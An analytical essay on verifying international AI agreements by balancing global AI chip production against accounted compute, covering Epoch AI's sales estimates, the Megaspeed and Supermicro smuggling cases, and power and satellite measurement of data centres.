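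The supply side uses other data, but they are imprecise. Industry reports put CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. For wafers from TSMC's most advanced process, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. By comparison, Janot and Jadach put the theoretical error in LEP's luminosity at 0.037%. Customs records don't make the supply estimate more precise either, since Epoch AI uses them to estimate each country's share of AI computing power, not the world total.

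Two estimates can also agree without being independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the computing work that Chinese AI needs and got 2.8 million H100e. A colleague's count of the supply, published the day before, had come to 2.7 million, and the article admits that its own estimate involved much more guesswork.

Parties to an agreement could measure chip production far more accurately than outsiders can. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors with access to those factories could count the chips instead of dividing revenue by price.

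The fourth condition, that a hidden thing can't avoid contributing, holds best. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace at some point. These are good reasons to write the balance in chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, because a developer could spread a run over many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, which existing data centres have plenty of power to run.

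The balance misses some chips, much as the LEP count missed sterile neutrinos. Definitions of an AI chip usually exclude consumer graphics cards, and Epoch AI tracks only the five largest designers. A chip missing from both the production total and the accounts adds nothing to the residual.

The balance also cannot detect a secret run on chips that the verifier thinks are serving customers, just as LEP would have counted a new particle under hadrons if the particle's decays had looked like ordinary hadronic ones. In Parshall's terms, the balance can establish "completeness" (the verifier knows of all the chips) but not "correctness" (their owners use them as declared).

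### How precise the count has to be

Suppose the residual is exactly zero, with a standard error σ and normally distributed errors. The 95% upper limit on hidden compute is then 1.645σ. To exclude the reference run, this limit has to be below 290,000 H100e, so σ has to be below about 180,000, or 0.9% of a stock of 20 million (roughly the world total at the end of 2025). For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, σ has to be below 18,000, or 0.09%, and for Parshall's two-year version of the 10²⁷ run, below about 12,000, or 0.06%.

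These errors apply to the whole balance. If its three terms have equal and independent errors, each term must be known to within about 100,000 H100e to exclude the reference run.

A residual of exactly zero would also be lucky, because an unbiased measurement comes out above zero half the time even if nobody is hiding anything. With σ at 180,000, any residual above zero would make the limit too high to exclude the reference run. For a 95% chance of excluding it when no such run exists, σ has to be about 88,000, or 0.4% of the stock.

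That is 0.30 of a reference run, which matches ALEPH's error of 0.30 of a neutrino type in October 1989. LEP's final error of 0.0074 of a neutrino type would correspond to about 2,100 H100e, or 0.01% of the stock.

LEP had two advantages in reaching such precision. A fourth neutrino would have added 6.7% to the Z's width, while a reference run takes only about 1.4% of the 2025 stock. LEP's random errors also shrank as events accumulated, whereas a wrong assumption about prices can introduce the same error every quarter.

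Public chip data fall far short of the standard. Epoch AI's 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000. The width of that range, for only two models in one quarter, is nearly the size of a reference run, and Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in its others. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the "Other" category in its ownership data, which had inflated the category, and the total, by about a million H100e, or 5%. The mistake was as large as three reference runs, and it was in the category where a hidden run's chips would most likely appear.

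### The requirement tightens as the stock grows

A run of a given size becomes a smaller share of the stock every year. Computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Growth has slowed lately, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 2.6-fold for the year to late 2026. This is what each rate would mean for the reference run, with a residual of zero:

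| End of year | Stock at 2.6-fold growth | Largest σ allowed | Stock at 3.3-fold growth | Largest σ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 0.9% | 20 million | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 52 million | 0.34% | 66 million | 0.27% |
| 2027 | 135 million | 0.13% | 218 million | 0.08% |

For a verifier who cares more about what a model can do than about how many operations went into it, σ has to fall faster as a share of the stock. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, σ has to be about 0.11% of the stock at the end of 2026, even at the slower growth rate.

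The table assumes that the whole stock stays equally uncertain. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, new chips would add little to the error, and the uncertainty would lie in chips made before tracking began. That older stock would stop growing and gradually wear out. Tracking from the end of 2025 would have left about 20 million H100e to reconcile from old records, while starting a year later leaves more than 50 million.

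## Chip shipments: the total, and the chips missing from the record

Nobody registered AI chips as they left the factory, so the production total for existing chips has to come from sales. Sales are a fairly good source because the payments are large enough to show up in the accounts of listed companies. At about $25,000 each, the H100s for a reference run would cost some $7 billion. There are also few suppliers. Going by the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia and Google shipped 87% of the computing power sold by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Every industry uses electricity and cooling, so a verifier who started from those totals would first have to subtract the rest of the economy's use.

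### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, but not how many chips it shipped. Epoch AI gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. Take the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and keep the part Nvidia calls "Compute", which is 80% to 85% of it. The rest is networking equipment. Remove another 1% to 5% for software and cloud rental.
2. Divide what is left among the chip models, mostly by using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results.
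3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated price, which gives a number of chips.
4. Convert the chips to H100e.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100. Epoch AI puts the price of the main Blackwell product at $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, so $11 billion would buy 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the total is 655,000 to 833,000 H100e. Uncertainty about the price alone, for one family of chips in one quarter, produces a range more than half a reference run wide.

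Prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia negotiates them privately. Press reports in 2024 put the H100 at $20,000 to $40,000, and in some it was unclear whether the price was for a bare chip or a chip's share of a finished server. Nvidia sells both, and earns more revenue per chip from servers. Epoch AI allows for this by widening its price ranges for the H100 and H200, to $25,000–32,000 in 2024 and $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

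In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His Blackwell figure was for dies, the pieces of silicon inside each package. A Blackwell package holds two dies but is usually counted as one chip, so the figure equals 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

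The two errors partly cancel. The model overestimated Hoppers by about 300,000 H100e and underestimated Blackwells by 1.15 million, a net shortfall of 850,000 H100e. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices too high, and didn't pursue the difference because the totals were not far off. That is sensible for tracking an industry, but 850,000 H100e is almost three reference runs, and nearly five times the largest standard error that would still let a verifier rule out one such run.

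The match on Hoppers is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to a later entry in You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made the Nvidia model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the number of Hoppers above what Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. Using the disclosure this way makes sense for getting the best estimate, but it means the disclosure can no longer serve as an independent test of the prices.

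### The other designers

For the rest of the market Epoch AI has less to go on. Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 show how much depends on each kind of evidence:

| Designer | Shipped (H100e) | What Epoch AI's estimate starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | A supplier's revenue, estimated costs and profit margin |
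| AMD | 226,000 | An estimated part of reported revenue, and estimated prices |
| Amazon | 221,000 | One disclosed chip count, spread over time |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Other analysts' estimates |

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, and its executives have said that custom AI chips account for 65% to 70% of it, which was $8 billion to $8.5 billion in 2024. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta disclosed spending with Broadcom leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and then adding Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and $14,300 at the higher one, so the lower margin implies 43% more chips for the same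 spending.

The mix of chip models matters just as much. In January 2026 the team decided, on expert advice, that Google had switched to each new TPU generation faster than it had assumed. This and some smaller changes raised the estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5% (You et al.).

Amazon provided the clearest test of a published range. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It had used satellite data and company statements to estimate that two large campuses held 1.3 million chips, and judged that this was about half the total. A month later, Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times that number, which was well below the plausible range. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, the difference is about 730,000 H100e,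 or two and a half reference runs.

AMD has said its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue only as part of a division that also sells ordinary server processors. Epoch AI therefore has to guess the AI chips' share of that division's revenue, and its guesses for the first three quarters of 2025 range from 25% to 53%.

Huawei has no revenue figure to divide, so Epoch AI combines the estimates of other analysts, who disagree about how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000, perhaps because it counted just the chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mainly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e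 with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 by the same conversion, so Epoch AI's range is narrower than the spread of the estimates it draws on.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI has added to its data, says in its annual report how many chips it made in 2025 (127,673) and how many it sold (117,436). These counts are more useful than revenue. If Nvidia and Google published them too, most of the guesswork about prices and margins would be unnecessary.

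The data leave out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and some start-ups. Epoch AI thinks they supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. Ten per cent of the stock would be 2 million H100e.

### Twenty million sold, perhaps sixteen million running

More than half of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. Sales have grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

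Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. If it takes two quarters, the estimate falls to about 12 million.

The one-quarter figure is based on a May 2025 statement by CoreWeave, a cloud company, that its hardware took about three months to install. By late in the year CoreWeave had cut that to weeks, which would put the number of H100e running closer to 20 million. But Nvidia may book revenue when it sells to a server maker, before the final customer has received anything, which would lower the number. So anywhere from 12 million to nearly 20 million H100e may have been running. The difference between those figures is as large as 27 reference runs, so a cautious verifier would count every chip sold as running.

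### From buyers to owners

For the accounted term, a verifier needs to know who owns the chips as well as how many there are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. This concentration helps a verifier because these are large public companies with a lot to lose from a false declaration.

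Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner, because the two companies kept them through 2025. Nvidia's are harder because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, and the company that pays it may not end up with the chips. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for "approximately 50%" of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among individual companies using analysts' estimates from 2024, and checks the results against what Microsoft and Meta spent on equipment and buildings. The analysts' estimate for Meta implied that the share of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia fell in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to about 13%.

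Figures for a single company can differ widely. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024. Meta had said at the start of that year that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, but it never confirmed doing so.

Errors in dividing chips among the five companies have little effect on the balance, because a chip assigned to Meta instead of Amazon is still counted. Errors in the group's total share matter more. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so each percentage point is about 30,000 H100e. If the true share was 48% and a verifier assumed 50%, the verifier would credit the five companies with about 60,000 H100e from that quarter that were somewhere else.

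Everything that can't be assigned goes into the "Other" category, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of who is in it.

### Fifty thousand chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, is the best-documented case of a company importing more chips than were catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg compared customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, which Thairath Online also describes, with Nvidia's records of the hardware at those sites. According to the customs data, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The servers and racks Nvidia had catalogued held the equivalent of about 86,000.

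The difference is 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes about four fifths of them are Blackwells, which makes the total roughly 111,000 H100e. A developer who had all of them in one place could complete the reference run in about 260 days at 16-bit precision, or about 130 days at 8-bit.

Several harmless explanations are possible. The chips may have been in warehouses or on their way to a site. According to Crypto News Navigator's retelling of Bloomberg's report, most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, but another batch had come only the month before. Megaspeed may have had sites that Nvidia didn't catalogue, or may have resold hardware to a lawful buyer. Customs declarations also contain errors.

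The declared value suggests that the customs records counted each Blackwell as one GPU. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 per GPU, which is a normal price for a mixture of whole Hoppers and whole Blackwells. If the records had counted each Blackwell as two GPUs, a difference in units like the one with Huang's 6 million Blackwells could have explained much of the gap between the two counts.

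The harmful explanation is that some of the chips went to China in breach of US export controls. The gap alone doesn't prove that, and it is even weaker evidence that anyone assembled the chips into one cluster or trained a model on them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate accounts for this uncertainty by letting the number diverted to China vary from zero to 50,000.

In April 2026 a data-centre operator ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and gave 68.4 MW of its power capacity to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That is enough to power nearly 70,000 H100e at roughly one kilowatt each. Some of the chips Nvidia catalogued may therefore have since moved or changed hands.

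In November the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq reported in *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in 2024, that Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that they inspected Megaspeed in person around June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. If Crypto News Navigator's date for the last batch is right, hardware was still arriving several months later, presumably from other suppliers, and Nvidia's own sales records would not have been enough to count it.

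On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which means they need a licence, normally refused, to obtain US technology. In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, does not say that a diversion occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Singapore is still investigating the company, although it found no basis for prosecuting the former chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

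According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), Megaspeed announced that it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. This may be the most useful development for the balance, because a list of serial numbers and locations that inspectors could check would settle how many chips are missing. The company was only starting to draw up such a list about two years into a US inquiry that had drawn on sales records, customs data and a visit to the premises.

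### The Supermicro case

In the largest case so far, US prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that was allegedly sending it on to China. Working from that dollar value rather than an inventory, Epoch AI estimates that the hardware contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half of them were Blackwells.

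It is less certain how many of the servers reached China. The indictment explicitly alleges this only for servers worth $510 million, in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the company could not have used what it was buying and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China. Counting only the explicit allegation, the total would be about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses a range from 70,000 H100e, if half the servers arrived, to 141,000, if all did.

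The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer well before the indictment appeared, so officials knew about this case long before the public did. A government may therefore have a smaller residual than outsiders do, and it may already be investigating other cases privately.

Neither case affects the sales total, because Nvidia was paid for these chips and Epoch AI counted them. They are missing only from the record of who owns which chips. At the end of April 2026, Epoch AI began including smuggled chips in its ownership data, which presumably moved some of them from "Other" to China.

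### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one from chips that leave legal channels and one from chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both, so the two results ought to agree. Both estimates cover only hardware physically brought into China up to the end of 2025. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal.

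For the diversion estimate, the team collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering twelve cases and totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine tenths of that. The team then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. The resulting estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

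Most of that range comes from one assumption, the share of smuggling that has come to light. A rough version of the calculation makes this visible. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two big cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and its typical discount of a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000. The total then depends on what to divide by:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) | In reference runs |
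|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 5.3 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 0.7 |

Epoch AI's range for this share is 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). Varying the share across that range, with everything else fixed, reproduces nearly the whole published interval.

Nobody can calculate the detection rate from the detected cases alone, so Epoch AI used other offences as a guide, with detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but the small number of cases is a bigger problem than the choice of comparison. Two cases account for most of the detected chips. A rate of 25% is therefore a guess that three times as many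 chips remain undetected, and one more case the size of Supermicro would change the estimate substantially.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. This method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers and the New York Times nearly 100, though their reporters spoke to only some of them. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges gives anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. After allowing for chips that never reach the open market, Epoch AI's estimate for both years has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3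 million.

Epoch AI then combined the two estimates by drawing values at random from each distribution and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. It is about 4.5 reference runs wide, and its lower end happens to equal one reference run.

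The combined median lies closer to the resale figure, even though that figure had less weight, because both distributions have long upper tails that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, and narrows it too much if the two calculations share errors. Several cases appear in both calculations, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. A cautious verifier could reasonably use the upper end of the resale estimate, 2.3 million H100e or nearly eight reference runs, instead of 1.6 million.

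Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk extended its work to 2025. Epoch AI gives the comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
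| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ by about a quarter in chips and by almost half in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. For 2025 it assumes roughly equal numbers of Blackwells and older chips, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The overlap between the ranges is only modest support for any of them, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its calculation. An error in the CNAS assumptions about sellers would therefore affect all three estimates.

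According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, US officials estimated in 2025 that far fewer restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, only about 25,000. People Bloomberg consulted doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The Supermicro indictment makes the 25,000 estimate hard to defend. At the average price in that case, servers worth $510 million hold about 16,000 chips, and prosecutors say the servers arrived within two months. New cases are still appearing, including November 2026 charges over 917 servers, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 more chips.

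None of these totals describes a single cluster. Many of the sellers that reporters found had dozens of chips at a time, and one described typical orders of 200 or 300. Chips bought that way probably ended up with hundreds of different users. But the balance is the same whether 660,000 H100e are scattered or in two buildings, so a verifier has to include all of them in the residual until someone finds them.

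### Other errors, and which way they push

Some errors make the residual too large, which only weakens the limit, but others make it too small and could hide a run.

Double counting can make the residual too large or too small. When Epoch AI counted Oracle's chips twice, it inflated the total, so the residual came out too large. Counting rented chips twice could make it too small. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. A verifier who added up what each company declares could count those chips once for xAI and again for Anthropic. The accounted compute would then be 300,000 H100e too high, which is just enough to hide a reference run. OpenAI rented about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the same mistake there would hide nearly six reference runs. A verifier can avoid double counting by identifying chips by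 serial number or building instead of relying on company statements alone.

Besides Nvidia's unsold H200s, the sales total misses about 10,000 chips that Cambricon made but didn't sell in 2025. Write-offs can make stored chips even harder to track. In mid-2025, Intel wrote off $361 million of inventory connected with its Gaudi AI chips. A write-off only changes the books, so any finished chips in that inventory may still work.

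Retired chips have the opposite effect, because the sales total still includes them. So far the error is small relative to the total. Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Compute in the year to January 2023, according to You and colleagues, mostly from the A100, the H100's predecessor. At about $12,000 per chip and a third of an H100e each, that is roughly 300,000 H100e, which is only 1.5% of the 2025 stock but enough for a whole reference run. The error will grow as the much larger numbers of chips sold in 2023 and 2024 wear out.

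China's domestic production has the least evidence behind it of any part of the total. SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei in 2025 come to about 550,000 H100e, while the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to about 150,000 at most. The difference is larger than a reference run, and customs records and Western companies' accounts can't settle it. If the true number is higher than the one a verifier uses, the balance misses the extra chips. Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs in 2026, and Cambricon set a target of 500,000 chips, more than four times what it sold the year before.

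## Electricity, cooling and heat: measuring sites from outside

Chips can be missing from sales and customs records, but they need electricity to compute, and nearly all of that electricity leaves the building as heat. A chip works by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch pushes a little electric charge through material that resists it, which turns the energy into heat. The chip does no mechanical work and stores no energy, and the light that carries its results out through optical fibres takes only a tiny amount of energy with it. The energy used by fans and pumps also becomes heat as the air and water they move slow down. A data centre that draws 300 MW therefore has to get rid of 300 MW of heat for as long as it runs, or its chips will overheat.

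An outsider can measure this flow of energy at the incoming power line, at the cooling equipment, or in the surroundings where the heat ends up. At sites that cool by evaporation, water use is another clue. Removing 300 MW of heat by evaporation alone takes about 10,600 tonnes of water a day.

Electricity, cooling and heat measurements all reflect a site's power use, so agreement among them can confirm only how much power it uses. If someone mistook a bitcoin mine for an AI site, readings from the power meter, chillers and thermal camera would still agree and would not reveal the mistake. The four LEP experiments' results agreed in much the same way while sharing a luminosity error.

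A meter records the energy a site uses, cooling equipment shows the most it could use, and a thermal image shows its heat at one moment. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so an analyst who correctly estimates a site's capacity from its chillers can still overestimate its consumption by a quarter or more by assuming it runs at full capacity.

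### Why a national total hides a large site

A site that draws 300 MW all year uses about 2.6 TWh. China generated 10,580 TWh in 2025 and the United States 4,520 TWh, according to Wikipedia figures collected by Keenable, so the site would use 0.025% of the Chinese total or 0.058% of the American one. A reference run lasts 100 days and uses 0.72 TWh, which is a smaller share of the year's total.

National electricity statistics balance far less closely. The US Energy Information Administration adds up generation and imports, subtracts exports and recorded use, and publishes the remainder as "losses and unaccounted for". This remainder is usually about 5% of supply and includes both the energy that power lines lose as heat and any gaps or errors in the data.

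| Quantity | TWh a year | Equivalent number of 300 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| One 300 MW site | 2.6 | 1 |
| All AI chips sold by late 2025, at full power | 88 | 33 |
| US losses and unaccounted-for electricity, at 5% | 226 | 86 |
| One year's growth in China, if generation grows 5% | 529 | 201 |
| US generation | 4,520 | 1,720 |
| Chinese generation | 10,580 | 4,026 |

The second row uses The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which puts the power needed by all those chips at just over 10 GW. Every AI chip in the world could have run at full power on well under half of the electricity unaccounted for in American statistics. A statistician could notice a single extra site in that remainder only by knowing the true line losses to about 1%, and these losses change with the weather and the load on the lines.

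Even if better meters measured American electricity supply as accurately as theorists knew LEP's luminosity, the error would be about as large as the site's consumption. That consumption might not be in the remainder anyway, because if the utility bills the site as a warehouse or a factory, it is already included in recorded use under the wrong category.

### Regions, load requests and private power stations

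The same 300 MW is much easier to notice in a smaller area. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so a hidden site there would raise the city's consumption by more than a third. If a region's electricity supply can be matched to its known uses to within 5%, a 300 MW load exceeds the error only where the region uses less than 6 GW. American intelligence analysts tried something similar in the 1950s, when they estimated the power supply of the Urals to work out how much was going to Soviet nuclear plants. Heavy industry makes this harder, since a large aluminium smelter can use as much power as the reference run.

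Grid companies also need to know about a large load years before it arrives, because they have to build lines and substations for it. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a shell company belonging to the data-centre developer QTS requested 616 MW. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* puts the first phase of the site at 448 MW of IT power, the capacity that serves the computers. Adding 40% for cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's usual allowance for such a company, gives 627 MW, within 2% of the request. The match is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI had used grid data as one of its inputs. The request also did not identify who would use the site, and Epoch AI still lists Meta's ownership of the chips as speculative.

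Planned load can also be a poor guide to actual load. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the first two buildings at the site will have only 737 MW of IT power by February 2027, or roughly 880 MW with overheads.

Some developers generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. To power its Colossus 2 site in Memphis quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*). A verifier who relied on Tennessee's electricity meters would have missed that supply. At the first Colossus site, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

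That case comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which also used the site's substations to estimate its grid supply. Memphis's utility had published a satellite picture that marked two of them, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study estimated that it was also about 150 MW. This was consistent with the utility's announcement that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW.

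A private power station keeps a data centre's load out of the public grid's records but produces other evidence. It needs a gas supply and usually an air permit, and its exhaust stacks are visible from above. A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity also gives off 450 MW of waste heat while producing 300 MW of power, which is more heat than the data centre itself gives off.

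### From a satellite picture to a number of chips

National and regional totals can at best suggest that a site exists. To size one, an analyst has to look at the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to do this with public information and commercial satellite images.

The search almost always starts with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the team looked over images of Madison County, spotted a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, which can look similar from above.

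Next comes the cooling equipment. Analysts identify its type, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans or the floor space the units take up. For this they need images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less. Epoch AI compared these features with the rated capacities of hundreds of commercial products and found strong relationships, which it uses to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The computers' power then follows:

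IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system also removes from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total power capacity to IT power. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

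One building at Google's Omaha data centre has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. This close match supports only the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each of the campus's three working buildings at 79 MW of IT power, far less than 210 MW of cooling could support. Presumably some of the capacity is spare, or the team relied on other evidence instead of the formula.

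To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server and network overhead)

Analysts can't see the chips, so they usually infer the chip model from who owns the site and when it opened, allowing for the typical three months between sale and use. For example, the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin has 369 MW of IT power and opened in April 2026, so Epoch AI assumes it uses Nvidia B200s. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts in the type of server Epoch AI uses as its reference. Multiplying by an overhead of 1.74 gives 2.09 kW per chip, so the building has enough power for about 177,000 chips. Each chip counts as just over 2.5 H100e, which gives the listing's total of 446,000 H100e.

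Finally, the team compares the result with any documents it can find. Diesel backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which shows their number and capacity. Their total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for much less than their peak. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

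Permits describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and Epoch AI now expects it to draw 2,263 MW of IT power and about 2.7 GW of total power in 2028.

### How far off the power estimates are

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that range is about 214 to 420 MW. Product specifications would allow a larger error, because the same chiller can remove up to twice as much heat, or half as much, depending on how its owner runs it.

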